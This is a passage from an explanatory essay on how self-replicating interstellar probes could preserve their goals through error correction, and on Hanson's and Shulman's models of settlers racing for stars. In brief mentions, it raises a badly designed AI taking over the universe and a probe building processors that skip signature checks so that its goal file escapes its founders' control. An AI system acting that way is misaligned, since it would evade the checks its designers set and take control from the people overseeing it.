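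| Copies compared | Chance that a given bit is wrong | Expected errors per copying | Expected errors in 10²⁰ copyings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 8,000 | 8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.4 billion |
| 5 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.000008 |

10²⁰ copyings would be enough to put a probe at every star in a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each. Three copies of the goal would be enough to protect a single lineage, since ten thousand rounds of copying across the Milky Way would produce an error about once in four million attempts. With five copies, even one wrong bit in all 10²⁰ copyings is unlikely.

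Finnveden and his co-authors make the same point in general terms: the chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. They add that plain repetition is a wasteful way to get this protection. According to the noisy-channel theorem, a long enough message can have an error probability as low as anyone likes at the cost of a small constant multiple of its length, and the best modern codes come close to the theoretical limit. In some codes, any N undamaged pieces out of M are enough to rebuild the whole message. If M is twice N, half the pieces can go missing without any loss. (That holds if the machine knows which pieces are bad. Silent errors use up the spare capacity twice as fast.)

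The probe also has to calculate reliably. It can do this by breaking the work into steps, running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. For a computation of w operations, the total number of operations, including repeats, grows in proportion to w log(w). Going from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ operations therefore only doubles the number of repeats needed per operation.

Damage also builds up in flight, and a voyage between galaxies could last billions of years. Let r be the small chance that a given bit flips during the voyage. If three copies sit untouched until arrival, the majority is wrong about that bit with a probability of about 3r². If the probe compares and repairs its copies n times on the way, the probability falls to about 3r²/n. With five copies, it falls from about 10r³ to 10r³/n², so a thousand repairs would make an error about a million times less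 likely. Leaving a probe completely dormant is therefore riskier than it looks, however many copies it carries.

A cryptographic hash can reveal damage to a file but cannot repair it. It reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint. A damaged file would match the original 256-bit fingerprint by accident about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. If the fingerprints differ, the factory discards the file and fetches another copy. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a simpler checksum that works as an activation key. If the key is wrong, construction stops, or the new machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

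*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes layers of such codes and a cap on the number of generations, modelled on the Hayflick limit, the number of times a normal human cell can divide. The cap would limit the spread of any mutant that got past the codes. It would also stop unmutated probes from copying themselves, so builders who wanted to cross the Milky Way in ten-light-year hops would have to set it above ten thousand generations.

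### Errors in the workshop

A probe with an error-free file could still build a faulty factory. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) argues that manufacturing errors could stop an expansion without "a single bit being changed". Machines cut, weigh and weld with limited precision, and slightly inaccurate machines build slightly worse ones. Cells face the same danger because ribosomes build proteins and are partly made of protein themselves. If ribosomes are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses, but if they are accurate enough, the error rate stabilises, as it normally does in living cells.

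In Kowald's toy model, each generation of probes loses 5 per cent of its function, so generation n works at 0.95ⁿ of full function and takes 425/(0.95ⁿ − 0.1) years to build a probe. The build time is 500 years for the first generation and grows without limit as function falls towards 10 per cent. If stars are five light-years apart and probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get past 225 light-years.

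The model assumes steady decline. Kowald admits that engineers could avoid it, but argues that they wouldn't bother, because tight quality control slows replication and builders who live for a few thousand years at most will prefer quick results from nearby stars to slow ones from distant stars. That may be right about explorers, but it is much less convincing about anyone who launches a probe to control what happens in a billion years. Such builders could have each factory calibrate its tools against something that doesn't wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, so that a worn parent doesn't pass on its inaccuracy. Even if the decline did happen, the lineage would die out with its goal unchanged.

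A defect could also copy itself. Freitas and Merkle quote a worry about the mechanical equivalent of prions, the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A flaw in a robot arm might leave the arm working but produce the same flaw in every arm it helps to build, so the flaw would pass from parent to offspring without appearing in the file. To change the goal, such a flaw would have to affect how the probe reads the file, perhaps by making every new processor misinterpret the same instruction. A hash of the file would not detect this, because the file would be unchanged. The parent would have to give its offspring test problems whose answers came from somewhere other than its own faulty processor.

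### Would a mutant spread?

Suppose an altered goal gets through anyway. It matters far more if its holders multiply faster than everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was responding to the claim that natural selection is inescapable wherever resources are limited and competitors pass on their characteristics. He objected that this leaves out how much selection there is, and answered with an equation by the population geneticist George Price. In full, it reads:

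Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

- z is the characteristic of interest. Let it be 1 for a probe with an altered goal and 0 for a faithful one. The average, z̄, is then the share of probes with altered goals, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over a generation.
- w is relative fitness, the number of offspring a probe leaves divided by the average for all probes.
- cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the characteristic. It is positive if altered probes leave more offspring than average, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the goal makes no difference or every probe has the same one.
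- E(wΔz) is the transmission term. Here Δz is the difference between a parent and its average offspring, and E averages this over all parents, with fertile ones counting for more. Copying errors enter through this term.

Yudkowsky uses the short version, which has only the covariance, and mentions corrections for cases where inheritance isn't straightforward. The long version is more useful for probes because it separates selection from miscopying. If every probe is faithful, z doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero. The transmission term is at most 8 × 10⁻²⁶ with the five voted copies in the illustration. If instead one probe in a million has an altered goal and leaves 1 per cent more offspring, the covariance is about 10⁻⁸, and the altered share rises to 1.01 in a million.

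Lewontin's three conditions are enough for some selection to occur. Yudkowsky argues that for selection to build anything complicated, the variation must also be large, its link with reproduction must last, inheritance must stay accurate over many generations, and frequent births must replace a large part of the population. Corporations compete and sometimes have offspring, but a company's character depends heavily on its executives, who can't be copied. DNA has about one error per 10⁸ bases per generation, so it can preserve a useful gene long enough for another gene to evolve to depend on it.

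Self-replicating nanomachines would also copy themselves digitally, but he expects them to vary too little for selection to act on. He imagines a nanomachine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a mutant, sped up by a chance prion, that takes 999.99999 seconds. The mutant would need about 100 million generations to double its numbers relative to the original. A population that doubled every generation would use up all the atoms in the solar system in fewer than 200 generations.

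That last step is weaker for interstellar probes. Nanomachines stop reproducing once they have consumed a planet, but probes keep finding new stars, and a lineage could go through thousands of generations before it ran out of stars. A goal with a 1 per cent reproductive advantage, starting in one probe in a million, would spread to half of a well-mixed population in about 1,400 generations.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a more serious gap. Yudkowsky's conditions apply to complex adaptations, but a dangerous change can be very simple. The commenter imagined nanobots that keep replicating until a separate circuit stops them. A single mutation that disables the circuit is enough to start runaway replication, even without selection. Value drift could be just as simple. Replacing "library" with "launcher" in a goal file isn't a complex adaptation, but it might make the probe breed faster.

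Still, probes scattered across a galaxy are not a well-mixed population. The scientists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes might stop the expansion by preying on the others. Wiley answers that predators must be able to catch their prey. The original probes are leaving in every direction at top speed, and a mutant that appears at one star starts behind most of them. Its descendants might overrun nearby stars, but they would struggle to catch the frontier. A mutant that appears on the frontier has no such disadvantage, so the fate of the lineage depends on whether one ever appears there.

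### Would selection bring mutation back?

In *Nature abhors an immutable replicator... usually*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer MSRayne suggests that copying errors will not stay rare. MSRayne argues that even where near-perfect copying is possible, replicating patterns tend to keep a significant mutation rate, because each consists of smaller patterns whose interests only partly coincide. Each part benefits if the others are "malleable". While the parts have roughly equal power, they all stay a little malleable, so the whole can adapt. A part with much more power can force its own pattern on the rest. MSRayne predicts that even a tiny natural mutation rate will tend to rise towards some fairly stable optimum, but offered the idea tentatively, saying it had come up the day before and might be entirely wrong.

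A commenter objected that error-correcting codes avoid the problem entirely. MSRayne agreed, saying that such codes bring the chance of mutation to "absolutely zero", and found this terrifying because if a badly designed AI took over the universe, its copies would never diverge into new species that might one day resemble us.

MSRayne conceded too easily, because the chance of a copying error is never literally zero. By the post's reasoning, even a rate of 8 × 10⁻²⁶ errors per copying should begin to climb. But the rate can climb only if a probe is built with a fault that weakens its error correction and then passes that fault on. At the illustrated rate, the first error of any kind would take about 10²⁵ copyings. Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, at 100 billion stars each, allows only about 2 × 10²¹ copyings if each star receives one probe, so the expansion would probably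 end before the first error occurred.

There is also some evidence that selection can favour more accurate copying. In *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024), a simulated DNA-copying enzyme evolved under selection for speed alone, and its error rate fell as well. Proofreading takes time, but if the error rate is high enough, an enzyme that makes fewer mistakes finishes the strand sooner. It is hard to say whether anything similar holds for a machine that already copies almost perfectly, because checking would then take more time than it saved.

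### How the protection could fail

The numbers in the table assume that errors in different copies are independent. Finnveden and his co-authors note that if a meteor hits a computer and damages every bit at once, no arrangement of bits inside it can preserve the information. Suppose that one copying in 10¹² suffers a fault that makes the same change in most copies at once. Then 10²⁰ copyings would produce 100 million altered probes, and using fifty copies instead of five would not prevent any of them.

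Meteors are among the easier cases because they leave obvious wreckage, and random damage to three copies would almost never change each one in the same way. Forethought proposes keeping copies far apart and replacing any that fail. A bug in the copying software is much more worrying, because it could write the same wrong value to every copy and then certify it as correct. The best defence is probably to have several teams write the copying and checking programs separately and run them on different kinds of hardware, though this helps only to the extent that the teams make different mistakes.

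The checker itself can also break. *Deconfusing AI and evolution*, a LessWrong post, describes an apparent regress in which a controller corrects a system's errors, something else has to correct the controller's errors, and so on. The post suggests redundancy as a way out, since five checkers that compare results can correct one another without a master checker. This seems right for random faults, but it helps less if a damaged probe never runs its checkers. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that would deal with this by encrypting the instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles the entire decrypted text. Even a probe that skipped its checks could not then build from a faulty file.

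Encryption also makes up for a weakness in another safeguard. Freitas and Merkle cite Yudkowsky's observation that human designs, unlike evolved ones, tend to be brittle, so most random changes produce a machine that doesn't work. This brittleness protects the factory much better than it protects the goal, because a probe with a changed goal can still have a working smelter. If the goal and the factory instructions share one encrypted file, an error in either ruins both.

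None of this prevents deliberate changes. Error correction preserves whatever was last written, including a mistake the founders made on launch day, and someone who edits the goal can also calculate a new hash. A digital signature is harder to get around, because nobody can sign a new version without the founders' secret key, and the founders could destroy the key after the launch. But a probe that builds its own processors could build one that doesn't check signatures. The file's safety then depends on whether the probe wants to keep it, as with the goal-guarding agent in the previous case, and competition may give even that agent reasons to redesign its descendants.

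### A fixed goal with changing methods

Perfect copying might also be a handicap. According to *Viral Evolution Under Physical Constraints*, a virus does best at an intermediate mutation rate. With too few mutations, it adapts slowly, for example in evading its host's immune system. With too many, it loses essential genes. Similarly, a lineage of probes that could never change might die out when it met a radiation belt, a shortage of some metal or a hostile neighbour, while a lineage copied less accurately would have chanced on a way to survive.

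But a virus exposes its whole genome to random copying errors because they are its main source of new designs, whereas a probe could produce new designs by reasoning. It could simulate a thousand kinds of smelter, build the best three, and send the results to its offspring in a separate file that any of them may rewrite. The probes would still check the goal file by majority vote among five copies, while everything else could change as fast as they learned. If the goal took up a thousandth of the program, the four extra copies would make the program only 0.4 per cent longer.

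The reply works only if the file holding the goal really is separate from the file holding learned methods. If learning can change the goal, error correction will copy the changed goal to the next star as accurately as it copied the original. Better methods also cannot always make up for a goal that slows the machines down, such as one that requires them to build libraries before launchers.

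## Settlers racing for unclaimed stars: Hanson's model

A probe that builds its library first loses time, but the delay may not matter if nobody else is heading for the next star. In the third case, many groups of settlers with different goals race for unowned stars, and each star goes to whoever lands first.

Several astronomers expected gentle civilisations to be the ones that spread through space. Michael Papagiannis predicted in 1984 that only those that gave up material growth for other goals would survive, and that they would fill the galaxy with ethical and spiritual societies. Sagan and Newman argued that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could settle much of the galaxy. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, quotes both predictions as examples of astronomers relying on intuition about how societies behave. His own model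 starts after the settlers have left and predicts which of them will end up at the front. He and the astronomers could therefore both be right, if only peaceful civilisations reach the stars but their most patient settlers still vanish from the frontier within a million years.

The paper's publication status is a little unclear. In a 1999 message titled *Burning Cosmic Commons*, Hanson reported that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper, but in 2008 he still listed it as a working paper. Most of its results follow mathematically from its assumptions, so the assumptions deserve most of the scrutiny.

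### The rules of the race

Hanson calls a place with concentrated resources an oasis. It might be a star with its planets and asteroids, surrounded by a desert of nearly empty space. A seed is whatever a colony sends out to start another colony. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), his essay describing the same race without the mathematics, suggests that a seed could be as small as a pollen grain or as large as a battleship. The library probe is a seed, and the factory it builds is the start of a colony.

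Selection needs variation, so Hanson assumes that the settlers' values are either diverse from the start or liable to change. He also assumes that colonies are independent enough to act on their values when they decide how to colonise. In his model, nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis. He thinks enforcement would be especially hard against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Technology has also stopped improving and is the same for everyone, which he finds plausible once the laws of physics are well known and engineers have explored most of the possible designs. Finally, the wave of colonisation has lasted long enough for selection to determine what happens at its leading edge.

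Perfect copying of values would not prevent this race, because groups that left with different goals would still differ. It would only stop selection from producing a group more eager to expand than any of the founders, as it could if values changed.

### The growth equation

Hanson's central quantity, G, is the number of live seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next set of oases:

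G = R(T − x/v) / (C(v,h) A(b(v,h)x))

- x is the distance a seed travels between oases.
- T is the time between generations, from one landing to the next.
- v is the seed's speed, so x/v is the time it spends in flight and T − x/v is the time its parent colony spent growing before the launch. (Hanson counts the time a seed needs to stop and settle in as part of this growing time.)
- R gives the resources a colony has after growing for that long, minus the fixed cost of building a launcher.
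- h is the seed's hardness, meaning how well it withstands dust, radiation and other dangers.
- C is the cost of one more seed, which depends on its speed and hardness.
- b measures how quickly danger builds up with distance for a seed of that speed and hardness. If b is halved, a flight is only as dangerous as one half as long used to be.
- A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the trip, on average.

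R divided by C is the number of seeds a colony can launch, and dividing that number by A gives the number that arrive. At the very front, almost every oasis ahead is empty, so each seed that arrives can found a colony.

A lineage's overall speed is x/T, the distance covered per generation divided by the time a generation takes. Under Hanson's frontier condition, the settlers at the front use the combination of x, T, v and h that makes x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more. A lineage with G below 1 would shrink with every generation and die out.

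### Why the fastest settlers end up in front

Suppose each colony at the front delivers two live seeds on average, so the number of settlers doubles with every hop. One colony could launch slightly earlier with fewer seeds and deliver only 1.9 on average. Its lineage would still grow, and it would pull ahead of the others. Unless every such lineage dies out, its descendants will eventually fill the stars that the slower settlers were heading for. An even faster lineage can then overtake them in the same way. This continues until G has fallen to 1 and nobody can go any faster without dying out.

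The argument needs only that some settlers launch early and that their descendants tend to do the same. It doesn't matter why the colony launched early. Its settlers might have been ambitious, afraid of their neighbours or following a religious calendar, or they might have wanted to build libraries and left too soon by mistake.

In the settlement model of *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), every settled system takes on the same properties as the original one and sends probes to whichever unsettled system they can reach soonest. The speed of the front depends on factors such as the range of the probes and the motion of the stars. Selection can't speed up the front, because every colony behaves the same way.

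### What a library costs

The following numbers are illustrative and not Hanson's. Suppose seeds travel 100 light-years between oases at half the speed of light, a colony's resources grow by 1 per cent a year, and each seed has a 1 per cent risk of being destroyed per light-year. This example leaves out the resources needed to make a seed and treats growth and risk as continuous.

About 37 per cent of seeds survive such a trip, so 2.7 must set out for each one that arrives. Growing by a factor of 2.7 takes 100 years, and the flight takes another 200. A generation therefore takes 300 years, and the frontier advances at a third of the speed of light.

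Hanson's formula for the speed of the wave, w, gives the same answer:

1/w = 1/v + (mortality per light-year) / (growth per year)

With these numbers, the equation becomes 3 = 2 + 1. The wave takes three years to advance one light-year, with two years in flight and one year replacing the seeds destroyed on the way. Because replacing seeds takes time, a seed in flight always travels faster than the wave.

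Suppose that one group of colonies spends 10 per cent of its output on libraries and the rest on seeds. Each of its colonies has to grow for about 10.5 more years to launch as many seeds as before, so a generation takes 310.5 years and the lineage advances about 3.4 per cent more slowly. By the time the leaders have crossed the Milky Way, the library-builders are about 3,400 light-years behind.

The handicap depends on the length of the hops, because the lineage spends extra time on libraries at each stop. If the hops were 10 light-years long, a generation would take 30 years, and an extra 10.5 years would slow the lineage by 26 per cent. With hops of 1,000 light-years, the slowdown would be only about a third of 1 per cent.

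### Life at the front

At a stable frontier, an average of one seed per colony survives to found a new colony. Hanson compares this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds to leave one successor. Whether a colony launches ten seeds or ten trillion, its lineage at the front grows no larger, because any spare growth has already gone into speed.

Hardening seeds can greatly reduce the number a colony must launch. Suppose that a trillion ordinary seeds must set out for one to survive. A seed twice as hard faces the same danger as an ordinary seed travelling half as far. If the risk per light-year is constant, the colony then needs to launch only a million seeds, the square root of a trillion. It would therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each seed. Doubling the hardness again would reduce the number of launches to a thousand.

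If the risk per light-year is constant, however, frontier settlers don't launch until their colony's growth has started to slow. Until then, the extra seeds they gain from another year at home outweigh the distance they lose. (Growth never slows in the illustration above, so there is no best time to leave.) Hanson infers that settlers with the preferences that selection favours wouldn't leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth there had begun to slow. They would also be infinitely patient about any investment whose returns kept up with the wave.

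In the 2008 essay, the settlers spend almost nothing on luxuries, exhaust each oasis without caring what happens to it after the seeds have gone, and live about as close to subsistence as most wild animals and most humans in history. Hanson insists they could still find value and happiness in their lives. He neither recommends this future nor warns against it. He estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

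### Behind the front

Seeds sometimes land early or late, so even a lineage with the best possible strategy will have members that fall behind the front. Most of the settled universe will eventually be far behind it, so the behaviour of these stragglers matters more to what fills the universe than that of the leaders.

To predict it, Hanson assigns a value U to landing a seed at an empty oasis at a particular place and time:

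U(here) = G × Q × U(next oasis)

Q is the chance that a surviving seed finds its target oasis unoccupied. A colony chooses its distance, timing, speed and hardness to maximise the right-hand side. So landing is valuable only because it leads to more landings, and a library at the oasis adds nothing to U.

Hanson derives the behaviour of the stragglers from this equation and some further assumptions about the shape of the wave. Later generations stay longer at each oasis before launching, become more numerous and fall further behind. As empty oases become scarce, they put more resources into finding out which ones are still free, and they accept poorer kinds. But no colony finds an oasis worth settling below a certain rate of growth, so some oases stay empty. If the main launch from an oasis has slowed its growth, the settlers who remain there want to leave as soon as possible.

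Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks almost untouched. The settlers use up the resources that support rapid growth and leave behind starlight and gas clouds that would take too long to exploit. He wrote the paper partly to ask whether such a wave of settlers could already have passed through our quiet neighbourhood.

The model's account of settlers behind the frontier depends much more on their values than the frontier condition does. Hanson argues that selection produces the fastest behaviour at the front, but he assumes that everyone behind it has the same preferences, inherited from ancestors who stayed in front. He acknowledges that the model leaves out changes in preferences caused by selection. He writes that its most serious gap may be that it omits the possibility of slower waves of settlers with substantially different preferences,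 who could live on what the first wave left behind.

His formula for the speed of the wave gives a rough idea of how large a second wave might be. Suppose the leftovers in the illustration support growth of only 0.5 per cent a year. The second wave then takes four years to travel each light-year, instead of three. If both waves started from the same place at about the same time, the second would have covered about 42 per cent of the volume that the first had. The library-builders could therefore put libraries across a large part of the settled universe even if they lost the race for the frontier.

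### Settlers who stay put

The 2008 essay gives a different picture of the region behind the front. Hanson still expects most stragglers to take wild risks to catch up. They would give up a safe, middling speed for a chance of going much faster, even at the risk of going much slower. But he adds that a lineage can remain competitive for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources at oases far behind the front. If a launch doesn't use up everything, the settlers who remain could give up the chase and develop their oasis instead.

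If some settlers stayed at every oasis, the whole region would soon be well developed. If they stayed at only a few, those oases could grow and then send seeds to the deserted ones nearby. Hanson assumes that anyone attacking a developed oasis would lose more than they could gain, so whoever develops it first can keep it indefinitely.

The settlers who fill the interior would therefore be those whose ancestors happened to leave somebody behind. Selection at the front works only weakly against leaving anyone, and it has little effect on what kind of settler stays. Hanson concludes that stay-put behaviour might be "somewhat arbitrary", depending on details of how settlers' tendencies vary and pass from one generation to the next. He also thinks local selection might eventually favour some kinds of stay-put behaviour over others, but he doesn't model this.

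So competition at the front could be fierce without determining the values of most of the settled universe. Even so, the interior might not keep the founders' values. A lineage might pass on its racing habits very accurately for thousands of generations while the values of its members who stayed behind changed at random, because those values made little difference during the race.

### What coordination would change

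Hanson's essay also describes how the race might never begin. In this scenario, a strong central government lasts for a million years and ensures that all settlers have nearly the same "personality", his term for an agent's strategies, goals, plans and other tendencies. Each settler would also have to prevent its neighbours, its descendants and its own future self from becoming very different. Colonisation would then be slow if all the settlers wanted it to be.

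Such a government would have to act early. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send a richer and more advanced fleet after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth and innovation slow, a runaway group has equally good technology and a head start. Pursuers can't exceed the speed of light, and a distant target can dodge long-range weapons by moving unpredictably. Eventually the distant settlers will be so numerous, varied and far away that threats and rewards from home have little effect on the frontier.

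*Against the Empire* (2008), which rejects the idea that advanced civilisations expand by default, treats Hanson's scenario as close to a reductio ad absurdum of expansionism. It argues that we should avoid such a future, since we have seen the possibility so early in our development. Seeing it early does help, because we can try to coordinate before the frontier is out of reach. But a civilisation would have to restrain every group capable of launching a seed. If it persuaded 99 groups out of a hundred, the remaining group might settle the frontier alone.

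Local cooperation doesn't end the race either. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion, Hanson suggested that well-coordinated regions would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Wei Dai asked whether the pressure would then apply only at the borders, leaving the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but that one would need a model to be sure.

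In his 2008 essay, Hanson also considers local cooperation within what he calls a thread, a region settled by a cooperating group and its descendants. Members keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. This saves resources, so threads that perform well slowly take over more of the frontier. Selection could therefore favour extreme cooperation within a thread, though threads would still race each other.

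### Short hops and long voyages

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that Hanson's model also depends heavily on the assumption that settlements are close together, which gives selection many generations to act on. The 2008 essay explicitly states that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in a single voyage. This excludes the direct launches to distant galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed, which would give selection very few generations.

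Sandberg analyses a race between two groups that start at the same place and time. Both can convert matter into launch energy, and neither can seize what the other has claimed. If each group can see the other's plans, the one with more resources wins completely, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. This advantage disappears if both groups reach a speed limit, such as the one set by collisions with dust. In this kind of race, having more resources at launch matters far more than generations of thrift, and the winners could have almost any values.

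Long-range probes might still make some stops. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light can reach 86 per cent farther if it stops every billion years to restore the speed it loses as space expands. It would then go through only thirty generations in 30 billion years. An extra 10.5 years at each stop would be trivial next to a billion-year flight.

Faster engines alone wouldn't have the same effect. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about selection in space, suggested that very efficient propulsion would let even slightly expansionist civilisations spread at nearly the speed of light, about as fast as extremely expansionist ones. This seems right for a single long voyage, but it can be wrong when settlers stop often. If the seeds in the illustration flew at almost the speed of light, a generation would take 200 years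 instead of 300, and the library-builders' extra 10.5 years would slow them by 5 per cent instead of 3.4. With faster flight, settlers spend a larger share of each generation at the oasis, where their values can affect speed most.

### From behaviour to values

Hanson concludes that selection should make settlers at the front "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". This also depends on his earlier assumption that colonies with different values will choose different colonisation strategies, because the quantities in the frontier condition (a distance, a time, a speed and a hardness) describe what settlers do, not what they value.

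Three lineages of probes might race for unclaimed stars. The first wants libraries and always builds them before launching more probes. The second also wants libraries but understands the race, so it launches first and builds only where this won't slow it down. The third wants only to be in front. The first lineage falls behind, but the other two may behave identically at the front. If they do, the covariance between fitness and goal in Price's equation is zero for these two. Selection has removed the habit of building too early, but the goal of building libraries survives in the second lineage.

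Hanson comes close to recognising this in his 2008 essay. He says his evolutionary approach needs enough stability of personalities across generations, enough generations of colonisation, and enough variation between personalities. Whether there is enough variation depends partly on whether settlers' stable tendencies are simple habits or broader goals. If a lineage inherits a simple habit, such as launching a fixed number of years after landing, selection could find a habit that works well on average, but the settlers might cope badly with an unusually crowded or barren region. Other settlers might want to win above all else and calculate the best move in each situation. Hanson thinks that even one or two such settlers at the start, given enough generations, could make the front behave much as his model predicts.

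However, those calculating settlers will behave the same way at the front whether they want victory for its own sake or consistently treat it as necessary for whatever else they want. The difference may become visible only when they fall behind. A lineage that wants libraries may then decide that the chase is hopeless and start building them, while one that wants to lead keeps chasing the front.

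Selection can act on that difference too. Stragglers sometimes catch up by luck, so a lineage that gives up too easily loses some chances to return to the front. This would favour lineages that keep racing for longer, and perhaps those that care about nothing else. But the pressure must be weak where the chance of return is tiny, and Hanson allows that settlers in this situation can stay behind without much harm to their lineage's position. A library-builder that stopped racing only when it was thousands of light-years behind would lose very little chance of returning to the front.

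*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* turns Hanson's argument into a general claim about values. Some values encourage expansion more than others, and, other things being equal, we should expect those values to be more common among the most powerful civilisations. The post calls this "trivially true" but leaves open how strong the effect would be. If a civilisation locks in its values early, competition within it can no longer change them, leaving only selection between civilisations. Selection would also be weak if groups with less expansionist values colonised first and pursued those values later. How weak depends on how much they would have to sacrifice what they care about to keep up.

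## Two civilisations with different goals and the same speed: Shulman's reply

A settler who wants libraries can launch first and build later, and so keep pace with settlers who want only to be in front. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Forethought paper on lock-in, put rough numbers on a similar idea in a 2012 blog post, "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading". The post provides the fourth case, in which two civilisations with different but fixed goals start from nearby stars at about the same time and settle an otherwise empty universe.

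Shulman imagines two civilisations, the Eudaimonians and the Locusts. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy and interesting lives. The Locusts want only to enlarge their territory as fast as possible, and they create much less welfare, or even misery, along the way. Shulman argues that the two would be almost equally competitive. This matters because if the Locusts were certain to take almost everything, people who care about good lives could do little for the far future, whereas an even split without waste would be half as good as a universe that the Eudaimonians had to themselves.

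### Expand first, build later

For most of the race, the two civilisations behave the same way. Eudaimonian probes land, build more probes and launch them at close to the highest possible speed. They turn to welfare only once they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies. Until then, their only handicap is the extra instructions they carry, and Shulman estimates how much those would slow them down:

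1. Any probe needs an AI, star maps and a large technical library, which together might fill many exabytes.
2. Instructions to create good lives eventually might add one part in a billion to that data.
3. Engines, shielding and factory equipment may outweigh the data storage by orders of magnitude, so the whole probe might be slower by only one part in a trillion.
4. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind.

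Crossing 0.01 light-years at nearly the speed of light takes less than four days, so the Eudaimonians could make up for ten billion years of handicap by launching four days earlier. Shulman adds that meteorites, supernovae and the uneven spacing of stars would affect the race far more.

A full description of a good life might take up a lot of space, but the probes could instead carry an instruction to obey later orders, which would travel behind the frontier. Those orders would have to leave fairly early, because the expansion of the universe eventually puts the farthest probes beyond the reach of any signal from home.

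Shulman's argument also depends on the universe being finite in practice. Suppose the two civilisations start ten light-years apart. With a handicap of one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians fall ten light-years behind after travelling ten trillion light-years. If unclaimed galaxies went on forever, the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond. But Ord's limit on how far anyone leaving now could travel is 16.5 billion light-years, about 600 times less than the ten trillion needed.

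Shulman's reply depends on the handicap being extremely small. If it were one part in a billion, the Eudaimonians would be ten light-years behind after 10 billion light-years, and the Locusts would win the most distant galaxies in every direction. Shulman offers his fractions as illustrations, and nobody knows enough about the design of such probes to check them.

Shulman also disputes how much of the universe the race would use up. Hanson expected settlers behind the front to waste enormous resources on a small chance of catching up. Shulman imagines them dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier. The Eudaimonians would also do this as long as they valued the expected gain in territory more than the resources they burned. But that gain shrinks as the universe fills up, because fewer empty galaxies are left for a faster probe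 to claim. The Eudaimonians would therefore cut back long before the end and burn nothing at the last galaxies they settled, while the Locusts would keep burning resources.

This matters because most of the territory is far away. If galaxies are spread evenly through a sphere, half of them lie in the outer fifth of its radius. The Eudaimonians would therefore win much of their territory late in the race, when they had little reason to burn it.

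### Foresight and self-control

Hanson largely accepted the argument in the comments. He agreed that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could get a large share of the unburned resources. But it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use an oasis for its own ends only once that oasis had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He wrote that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control".

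Another comment argued that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This seems right for a probe that evaluates plans by a fixed utility function. Such a probe calculates that launching now will lead to more good lives, so it isn't tempted to build early. The argument is less convincing for a probe whose goals are spread through its habits, since billions of years of practice at expansion might change those goals.

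The Eudaimonian instructions also have to survive billions of years of copying before any probe uses them. Selection won't preserve them, so they depend entirely on error correction.

A more sceptical commenter asked who would pay for such probes, since happy lives in a distant galaxy bring their sponsors nothing. One answer was that launching the first probes would take huge resources, and that few people would support machines that only reproduce, while probes that eventually created something valuable could attract more support. That is a reasonable guess about human politics, though a project could also attract support by promising its backers safety or prestige.

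The same commenter doubted that the Eudaimonians could keep the territory they had settled. If attackers had the advantage, every colony would have to spend its resources on weapons. The reply was that interstellar distances favour the defender, and that a threatened colony could at least use its resources quickly. But using them quickly might waste much of their value, because a computer can do more with the same energy when its surroundings are colder, and the universe is still cooling. In his paper on space races, Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

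### Two generations to every star

Shulman's probes still travel from star to star and then from galaxy to galaxy. They would make far fewer stops with direct launches. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that, apart from the risk of collisions, a distant galaxy is about as easy to reach as a near one because a probe coasts most of the way. A zigzag route through many stars would take longer than a straight line.

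Their plan starts with machines that take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which they estimate would take 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes at every galaxy within range. The range depends on the type of rocket the probes use to slow down at the other end:

| Rocket | Launch speed | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Launch energy, as time at the swarm's full output |
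|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

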